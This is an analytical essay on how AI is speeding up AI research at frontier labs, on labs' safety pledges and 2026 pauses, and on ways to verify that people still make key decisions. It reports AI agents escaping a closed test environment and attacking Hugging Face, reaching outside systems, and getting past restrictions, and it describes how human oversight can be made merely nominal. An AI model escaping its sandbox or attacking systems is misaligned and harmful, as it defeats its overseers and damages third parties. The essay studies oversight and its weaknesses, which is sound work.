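The best outside evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

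METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's speed-up to the use of AI and rules out faster growth in the computing power used for training, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the rise, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI.

The doubling may not last, and it may be smaller than it looks. The index covers well-specified tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement, and it provides little evidence about the choices in the last two rows of the table. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

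Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, may explain part of the rise. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to these models. A new method like this can raise the pace for a while without AI doing any research. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

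Staff surveys don't settle how much AI speeds up developers' work. Users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already faulted Anthropic's February risk report for drawing conclusions about automated research from a small and badly framed survey. The amount of code produced is a more objective measure but harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, provided the code is as good and as compact as before, though some of his colleagues disagree.

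METR saw nothing likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but said its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. Outsiders can't check this assessment because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. That evidence would let outsiders judge how dangerous the pace is, but according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

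### When people become the slow part

Suppose a research project needs five weeks to write code, three to run experiments, and two for people to decide what to try. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project shrinks from ten weeks to five and a half, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast overall. This is one reason why code counts overstate progress.

Human decisions now take up 36% of the time instead of 20%, so a company gains more by skipping them, as with takeovers once software has done the analysis. A company that skipped them would have been 1.25 times as fast as a careful rival before AI took over the coding, and would now be almost 1.6 times as fast. A research laboratory also repeats this cycle many times a year.

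Anthropic already faces a version of this problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the slowest step at the company. In one Anthropic scenario, described by The Decoder, people still set the direction while companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. Each person would then be responsible for the work of 100 to 1,000 people, and would probably approve much of it without really checking it.

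### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, requiring stronger safeguards for stronger models. It promised to define the requirements for each risk level before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 at the third level without publishing the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that it had replaced that promise in October 2024 and that its current policy did set thresholds for the fourth level.

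In a larger change in February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race model behaves similarly. But with four companies within 25 points of each other, a promise that applies only to a clear leader may rarely apply.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic's defence is that a pause by one laboratory would only change who leads. The company has called for a way for laboratories in several countries to slow down together and verify that they have done so. Critics doubt its sincerity. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he thinks Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead".

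OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has had a similar exception since April 2025. OpenAI can loosen its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment, and it must remain more protective than the rival. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards scored 8 out of 10 and the rival's scored 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still comply.

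The clause also requires knowledge that OpenAI may not have. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

### The call to slow down

In his September essay, Amodei asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on safety could keep up. He linked this goal to an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Pacing, as he defined it, does not mean halting training.

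Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and governments would then seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei said that some forms of coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support.

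The other companies supported the aim more than the plan. Altman made the same promise about evaluators. Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Withholding them would do little about delegated research, because the models speeding up Anthropic's work are already unreleased.

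Evaluators could confirm whether a company follows its own rules. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators full employee-level access, because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. The same conflict led Anthropic to remove evidence from METR's report, though METR did that investigation separately.

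On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, has no legal force, and leaves companies free to develop models as fast as they like and to decide how much research to hand to those models. Trump had refused to back a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

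### Five pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have nonetheless stopped some of their own work. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped an environment that was meant to be closed and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed less severe incidents in which its models had also reached outside systems during tests. In September, another OpenAI agent got past its restrictions.

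| When | Company | What it stopped or delayed | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| July and August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks | Other research, under tighter controls |
| August | OpenAI | Work on its Astra model outside high-security systems | Work on other models |
| August | Anthropic | Some outside cyber tests and its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Other training |
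| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Work on weaker models |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, and general releases of frontier models | Smaller-scale research |

OpenAI reported that in the week after it restricted Astra, the computing power used by models of that class fell by 59.2%, while the amount used by other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concludes that computing power freed by a new control "will naturally be channeled into alternative uses". A company can therefore pause its most dangerous model without slowing its research much, although the work it moves elsewhere may be less valuable.

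Anthropic's November delay went further because it postponed a new model, for at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. At twice the old pace, six weeks of progress equals about three months of progress at the old pace.

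Under another rule Anthropic adopted, a new model that advances the frontier cannot work on its successors for 14 days, except on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each model took six weeks to build and needed the previous model's help, a company could build almost nine models a year without a wait, between six and seven with a 14-day wait, and about three with a wait of 60 to 90 days. The real effect would be smaller because older models can fill in during the wait. METR's report shows three internal models finishing training between July and October, which suggests that a 60-day wait would often last until the next model was ready.

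Amodei recommends at least 60 days but chose 14, which roughly indicates how cautious he thinks Anthropic can be on its own.

### Rivalry against fear of accidents

One reading of these events is that competition weakens developers' restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI added provisions about competitors to their safety policies, and Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in the year that its chief executive called for a slowdown. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) says that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, though the head of its AI laboratory had supported the call. This source is a partisan repost and weak evidence. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses public documents about Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to argue that competition leaves ethics teams in place but reduces their influence. Frimpong's method can't show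 that competition was the cause.

The other reading is that a company can stop alone when it fears an accident enough. OpenAI said its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and it had no promise that Anthropic or Google would wait. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after listing its shares, when it had new investors to please. The shares were up about 8% in early trading that day, which is weak evidence that investors do not always punish caution.

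The July attack did little economic damage, so the damage a later attack could do probably mattered more. In an invented example, a pause costs a developer 20 in lost business and a serious accident would cost it 400. If the developer puts the chance of an accident at 1%, a pause could save it at most 4 on average, so it carries on. After an incident, it might raise its estimate to 10%. A pause that cut the chance to 2% would then save 32 on average, so it stops to make repairs. After the repairs, another pause could save at most 8, so it starts again. Developers who reasoned this way would pause briefly soon after incidents, as OpenAI did. This wouldn't explain Anthropic's November delay unless other companies' accidents also changed Anthropic's estimate of its own risk.

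The two readings are compatible, because each developer compares its own risk with what it would lose to its rivals, but they differ on what would make a longer pause possible. In the Council on Foreign Relations' article *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin writes that the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, since neither wants to slow down without an assurance that the other won't take advantage. But assurance doesn't help in a true prisoner's dilemma, and his description is closer to the version of the two-retailer example in which each firm does best by matching the other. If Martin is right about the companies' motives, evaluators who could prove that a rival had slowed down might be enough, but if the companies would race even with that proof, only a penalty would make them pause.

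A developer that fears accidents still has little reason to have people choose its research directions, because passing over a safer direction never shows up as an incident.

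## What keeps an agreed order in place

If AI developers, retailers or states agreed that people would keep making certain decisions, the agreement would probably last only if it met four conditions:

1. The parties can define which decisions it covers.
2. They can see when one of them breaks it.
3. They can punish a breach before it has paid off.
4. Each gains more from everyone's restraint than from a short lead.

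Two retailers could agree, for example, that their boards will decide on every purchase above $10 million. The threshold is clear, though it would let software make ten purchases of $9 million each. It would be much harder for either retailer to tell whether the other's board is really deciding.

### Fines and the time it takes to find a breach

In the earlier example of two retailers, with g and l both at 20, each earns 50 a year if both wait. A retailer that breaks its promise and delegates earns 55, a gain of 5. If there is a chance q that someone discovers the breach and fines the retailer F, it expects to pay q × F. It keeps its promise when

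q × F > 5

A fine of 6 is enough if every breach is discovered. If only one breach in ten is discovered, the fine has to exceed 50, which is a year's earnings.

Rivals with no regulator above them can still threaten to end the agreement. Suppose the retailers face the same choice every year, and each values next year's earnings at d times this year's. A retailer that delegates in secret gains 5 a year for k years, until its rival finds out. Both then delegate for good, so it loses 25 in every later year. With each year weighted by d, the years after discovery carry a share d^k of the total, so the retailer keeps its promise when

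25 × d^k ≥ 5 × (1 − d^k)

which simplifies to d^k ≥ 1/6. If d is 0.9, the threat still works when a breach takes 17 years to discover. If d is 0.5, perhaps because the chief executive expects to leave soon, it works only when discovery takes two years or less.

Both results become more demanding as the advantage grows. The last column of this table assumes that d is 0.9.

| Lone delegator's gain and holdout's loss (g and l) | Fine needed if discovery is certain | Fine needed if one breach in ten comes to light | Longest a breach can stay hidden |
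|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | More than 5 | More than 50 | 17 years |
| 40 | More than 25 | More than 250 | 6 years |
| 100 | More than 85 | More than 850 | 2 years |

An agreement that holds with today's software could therefore fail with better software, even if the inspectors and fines stay the same. The threat to end the agreement also creates a risk that a false accusation will end it. If there is a 5% chance each year that one retailer wrongly concludes the other has cheated, the agreement will last 20 years on average, even if neither cheats.

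Neither method works if a single lead ends the contest. A retailer that has bought its rival, or a state that can dictate terms to the others, will not lose 25 in later years, so the threat of that loss does not deter it. It may also be too powerful for anyone to fine. If a lead becomes decisive after three years, discovering a breach in the fourth is too late, however patient the parties are. AI developers that expect an early advantage to compound would need inspectors who can find a breach within months.

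### A breach that looks like compliance

A rival can't tell from a board's minutes whether the directors chose a takeover themselves or signed whatever the software recommended. Stock exchanges can check trading decisions more easily because every order passes through them.

An organisation may not know what it has delegated. *Who Can Say No?* cites a 2026 survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved AI agents running. A company that sells control tools commissioned the survey, so the figure is rough. The paper proposes a register in which each agent has a named owner, a stated purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. The register would help an inspector find agents that act by themselves, but not software whose advice people always follow.

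Many policies also require oversight that people can't provide. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a 2022 study by Green compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people work with computers, and concluded that people generally couldn't do what the policies required. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor, rejects the assumption that a decision isn't automated if a person supervises it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of officers who spent as little as 20 seconds before approving a target that software had suggested, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic.

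Reviewers may not realize that their own approval is nominal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote software. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. An inspector who only asks directors whether they reviewed a takeover carefully may therefore get an honest but wrong answer.

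### Tests of whether a person decided

How often people reject an AI's recommendations is a good test of whether they are reviewing them when decisions are frequent, but a weak one when decisions are rare. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an operator who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes isn't reviewing it. If refund software errs 5% of the time, the chance that 100 recommendations in a row are right is only 0.6%, so a clerk who approved all 100 almost certainly missed an error. If takeover software errs equally often, the chance that six in a row are right is 74%, so a board that approved all six may have studied each one carefully. Nobody knows how often takeover software actually errs.

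Refusals are also easy to manufacture. A manager can tell reviewers to reject one case in twenty, and software can add a few absurd targets for the board to turn down. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight, and recommends that inspectors also study individual cases. *Who Can Say No?* puts more weight on the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. A company could inflate that number too, by proposing plans it already intends to change.

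Inspectors can also compare the time a reviewer spent with the time a competent person would need. Twenty seconds is too short to judge a target, but a long review proves little, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it. *Who Can Say No?* suggests that AI developers publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. A developer could start timing the build late or define the check narrowly, so the paper would have an outside supervisor measure both times.

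Recording whether the reviewer looked at the underlying evidence may be more useful. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line exposing it. All 16 errors that got through came from reviews where the reviewer never looked at such a line. When reviewers were told that 3% of drafts were wrong, although the true figure was 30%, they looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. When they were told the true figure, they looked something up in every review. A company could therefore weaken its reviews by exaggerating how reliable its software is. If inspectors count lookups, though, reviewers can raise the count by opening documents without reading them.

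Random audits are harder to prepare for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the software, since these include any approvals given without a real check. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule of thumb for how many error-free audits a company needs before it can claim that review is unnecessary: about 3 divided by the error rate it is willing to accept. To support an error rate below 1% for refunds, a retailer needs about 300 error-free audits, which it could finish in a week or two. To support a rate below even 5% for takeovers, a company that makes three a year would need 60 error-free audits, which would take 20 years.

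Companies can influence audits by choosing the sample or the auditor. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that AI laboratories pay into a common fund, so that no laboratory directly pays its own inspectors. Planting errors makes it possible to test reviewers without waiting for real errors, but reviewers may catch planted errors more often than natural ones, so a good score can overstate how careful they are.

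*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends that reviewers write down their reasons for agreeing as well as for refusing. Software can now produce such reasons in seconds, and even honest ones can become a burden. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that American courts came to rely on written records and reasons because judges couldn't easily check whether an agency's decision was right. The paperwork then grew. One recent change to a single number in an air-quality standard took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation. Caputo would have courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI against set standards. This suits repeated decisions, such as benefit claims, better than decisions an agency makes once.

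Finally, an inspector can check whether a refusal has any effect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a review step that recorded a person's rejection but did not prevent the software from continuing. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends timed drills in which someone stops the system. A company can't easily fake a drill that an outsider watches. Such a drill shows that directors could refuse a takeover, but not that they would know when to.

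People have seldom tested these methods in real organisations. According to *LAAF* (2026), most independent evaluations of human oversight have used simulated conditions. The methods work best together, since a company that fakes its refusals might still fail a surprise audit. For strategic decisions, though, inspectors would have few cases to examine and no reliable answers to check them against. If they caught one breach in ten, the fine in the two-retailer example would have to exceed 50.

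### Laws that protect individuals

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to face decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. According to Mondaq, the right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. A company could also try to avoid the rule by having an employee sign each decision.

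The EU's highest court dealt with a version of that problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave banks a score predicting whether a person would repay a loan, and argued that the banks made the decisions. The court disagreed and held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to National Law Review. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the German judges' finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

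This is a promising way to identify nominal approval because it depends on how much the software's output determines the result, rather than on who signed. If a board accepted nearly every recommendation, the same reasoning would treat the software as the decision-maker. That reasoning could also catch a board that agreed with good advice after careful study, so a court would need evidence about how the directors worked. The regulation protects individuals, so it doesn't cover the choice of a takeover target.

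The EU's AI Act has more detailed rules on how people should supervise software. Under *Article 14*, the makers of high-risk systems must enable the people overseeing them to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. The Act requires two people to separately confirm a result before anyone acts on it only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, and governments can exempt the police and border authorities from this rule. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on the makers of these systems doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause over-reliance. For example, a bank could buy a system that complies and then give its staff 30 seconds to review each loan.

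Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The stated reasons were late technical standards, late national arrangements and a heavier burden on companies than expected. Legislators also wanted to support innovation but didn't cite foreign rivals, so the delay is weak evidence that competition defeats such rules.

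The transition rules may do more to encourage early delegation to AI. High-risk systems already in use when the requirements begin to apply are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. A lender that installs its software in November 2027 could therefore avoid requirements that a more cautious competitor would face if it waited another month.

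California's new law limits employers' use of software to fire or discipline workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first version in October 2025 because he thought it too broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). He signed a revised version in September 2026, and CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) gives the text. From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on software for these decisions. If they rely on it primarily, they must tell the worker and have a person corroborate the result.

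The required check can be superficial. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written for employers before the law passed, expects managers to consult evaluations, personnel files and witnesses. But the text also lets them use the data that went into the software. If a faulty time clock recorded a punctual employee as late 17 times, a manager who consulted the same records would confirm the mistake.

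The fine is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes $300 of a manager's time, the fine alone deters an employer from skipping the review only if the chance of being fined is above 60%. Courts can add punitive damages and legal fees, which may matter more. The law also makes breaches easier to prove. Once someone shows that an employer used such software for a dismissal, the employer, which has the records, must prove that it complied or that it didn't primarily rely on the software. The law exempts some federal defence, space and aircraft work, where international rivalry is strongest.

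### What company law asks of directors

Older rules do cover strategic decisions. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, every director must be a natural person, and the boards of two merging companies must approve the merger agreement themselves, without leaving that approval to a committee or to software. But a buyer can carry out the deal through a subsidiary, in which case the merger statute requires a vote from the subsidiary's directors but not from the buyer's board.

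Delaware's courts have also punished directors for approving decisions without properly reviewing them. In 1980 the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, agreed to sell it after a meeting of about two hours, without reading the agreement or commissioning a valuation. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the state's supreme court found them grossly negligent. The judges could fault the process without deciding whether the price was wrong, so they didn't have to wait years for a result.

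The threat to directors soon weakened. In 1986 Delaware let companies protect their directors from paying damages for carelessness, and many did. Delaware earns much of its revenue from company registrations and had reason to fear that companies would leave, so competition between states undermined a rule about human judgement. Directors still have a duty to inform themselves, and courts can still block a deal. Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on expert advisers, but the statute refers to persons, so it is unclear how far directors could rely on software alone.

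### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

American nuclear operators have kept a demanding agreement for more than 40 years. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. About every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with written standards and grades the plant. INPO shares the grades privately among the operators' chief executives.

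INPO can't close a plant, but the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that its managers had failed, and the top executives soon left. INPO's peer pressure seems to have worked only with a regulator's backing.

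Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO was only part of the reason, because federal regulation also became stricter and operators gained experience. Inspections can also miss serious damage. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining.

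Operators accept the inspections largely because an accident at one plant could turn the public against every operator. Federal law also makes every reactor owner help pay for a serious accident at any reactor. When INPO began, most operators had local monopolies, so they could share better methods without losing customers. Retailers are in nearly the opposite position, since one retailer's bad takeover usually helps its rival.

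AI developers fall somewhere between these two cases. An attack by one company's agents can bring investigations and stricter laws for every developer, but developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. The New York clearing house is perhaps a closer precedent. *Who Can Say No?* describes how, before the United States had a central bank, the clearing house's member banks examined each other when rumours spread, published what they found, and suspended or expelled banks that failed. Like AI developers, the banks competed for customers, but a panic at one could spread to the others. Developers that formed a similar club would need government approval, because competition law limits what rivals may agree to.

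### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it and then expanded a secret weapons programme, partly inside a civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

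Compliance with the treaty was hard to check for much the same reason that delegation to AI is. The treaty permits work on dangerous microbes for peaceful purposes, and the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, so an inspector would have to judge what the staff intended. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets. Anthropic gave a similar reason for withholding evidence from METR's report on its research.

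| Condition | INPO | Biological Weapons Convention | Rival firms that agree to leave takeovers to their boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear definition | Written standards for running a plant | Depends on the purpose of the work | Hard to define once software shortlists the targets |
| Visible breach | Inspectors inside every plant | No inspectors | Visible only from inside, and then only partly |
| Timely punishment | Peers, insurers and a regulator that can close a plant | Security Council, with a Soviet veto | None without a regulator or a court |
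| More to gain from restraint | An accident anywhere harms every operator | Probably, for states that had little use for the weapons | Only while the advantage is small |

The treaty survived the breach, and other states didn't restart their programmes in response. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military use for biological ones. Its loss from holding out (l in the two-firm example) was therefore small. States that thought they would lose a war if they kept people in charge of it would have a much stronger reason to respond to a breach in kind.

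### Whether buyers and insurers would reward caution

Even without a law, buyers, lenders and insurers could make waiting profitable. In the two-retailer example with g and l at 20, a reward of more than 5 for leaving takeovers to people, such as a cheaper loan or a lower premium, would reverse the incentive. But if a retailer whose board approves everything could get the same reward half the time, the reward would have to exceed 10, or 50 if that retailer could get it nine times in ten.

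Big investors have a particular reason to offer such a reward. *Who Can Say No?* points out that the largest funds own shares in nearly every large company, so they can't escape a mistake that many companies make at once. A fund that owned both retailers would earn 100 if both waited, 75 if one delegated and 50 if both did, so it would want both to wait. But the same fund would gain if both retailers' pricing software learned to keep prices high. Investors therefore have this reason to prevent only the harms that reduce their own companies' profits.

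Insurers have rewarded caution in the nuclear industry. The operators' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. That works because inspectors have seen the same kinds of plant many times and can tell which are well run. Insurers of AI have no comparable record, which helps explain why some have excluded AI losses instead of charging careless companies more.

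Buyers are most likely to pay for human judgement when they would bear the consequences of a mistake and can ask for a record of the decision, as a hospital can when it buys diagnostic software. Someone buying a kettle has no reason to care whether a person or an AI chose the shop's last takeover. A government that required a named, accountable person in all its contracts would put every bidder on the same terms, much as a law would. But buyers can also use their power to discourage caution, as in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.
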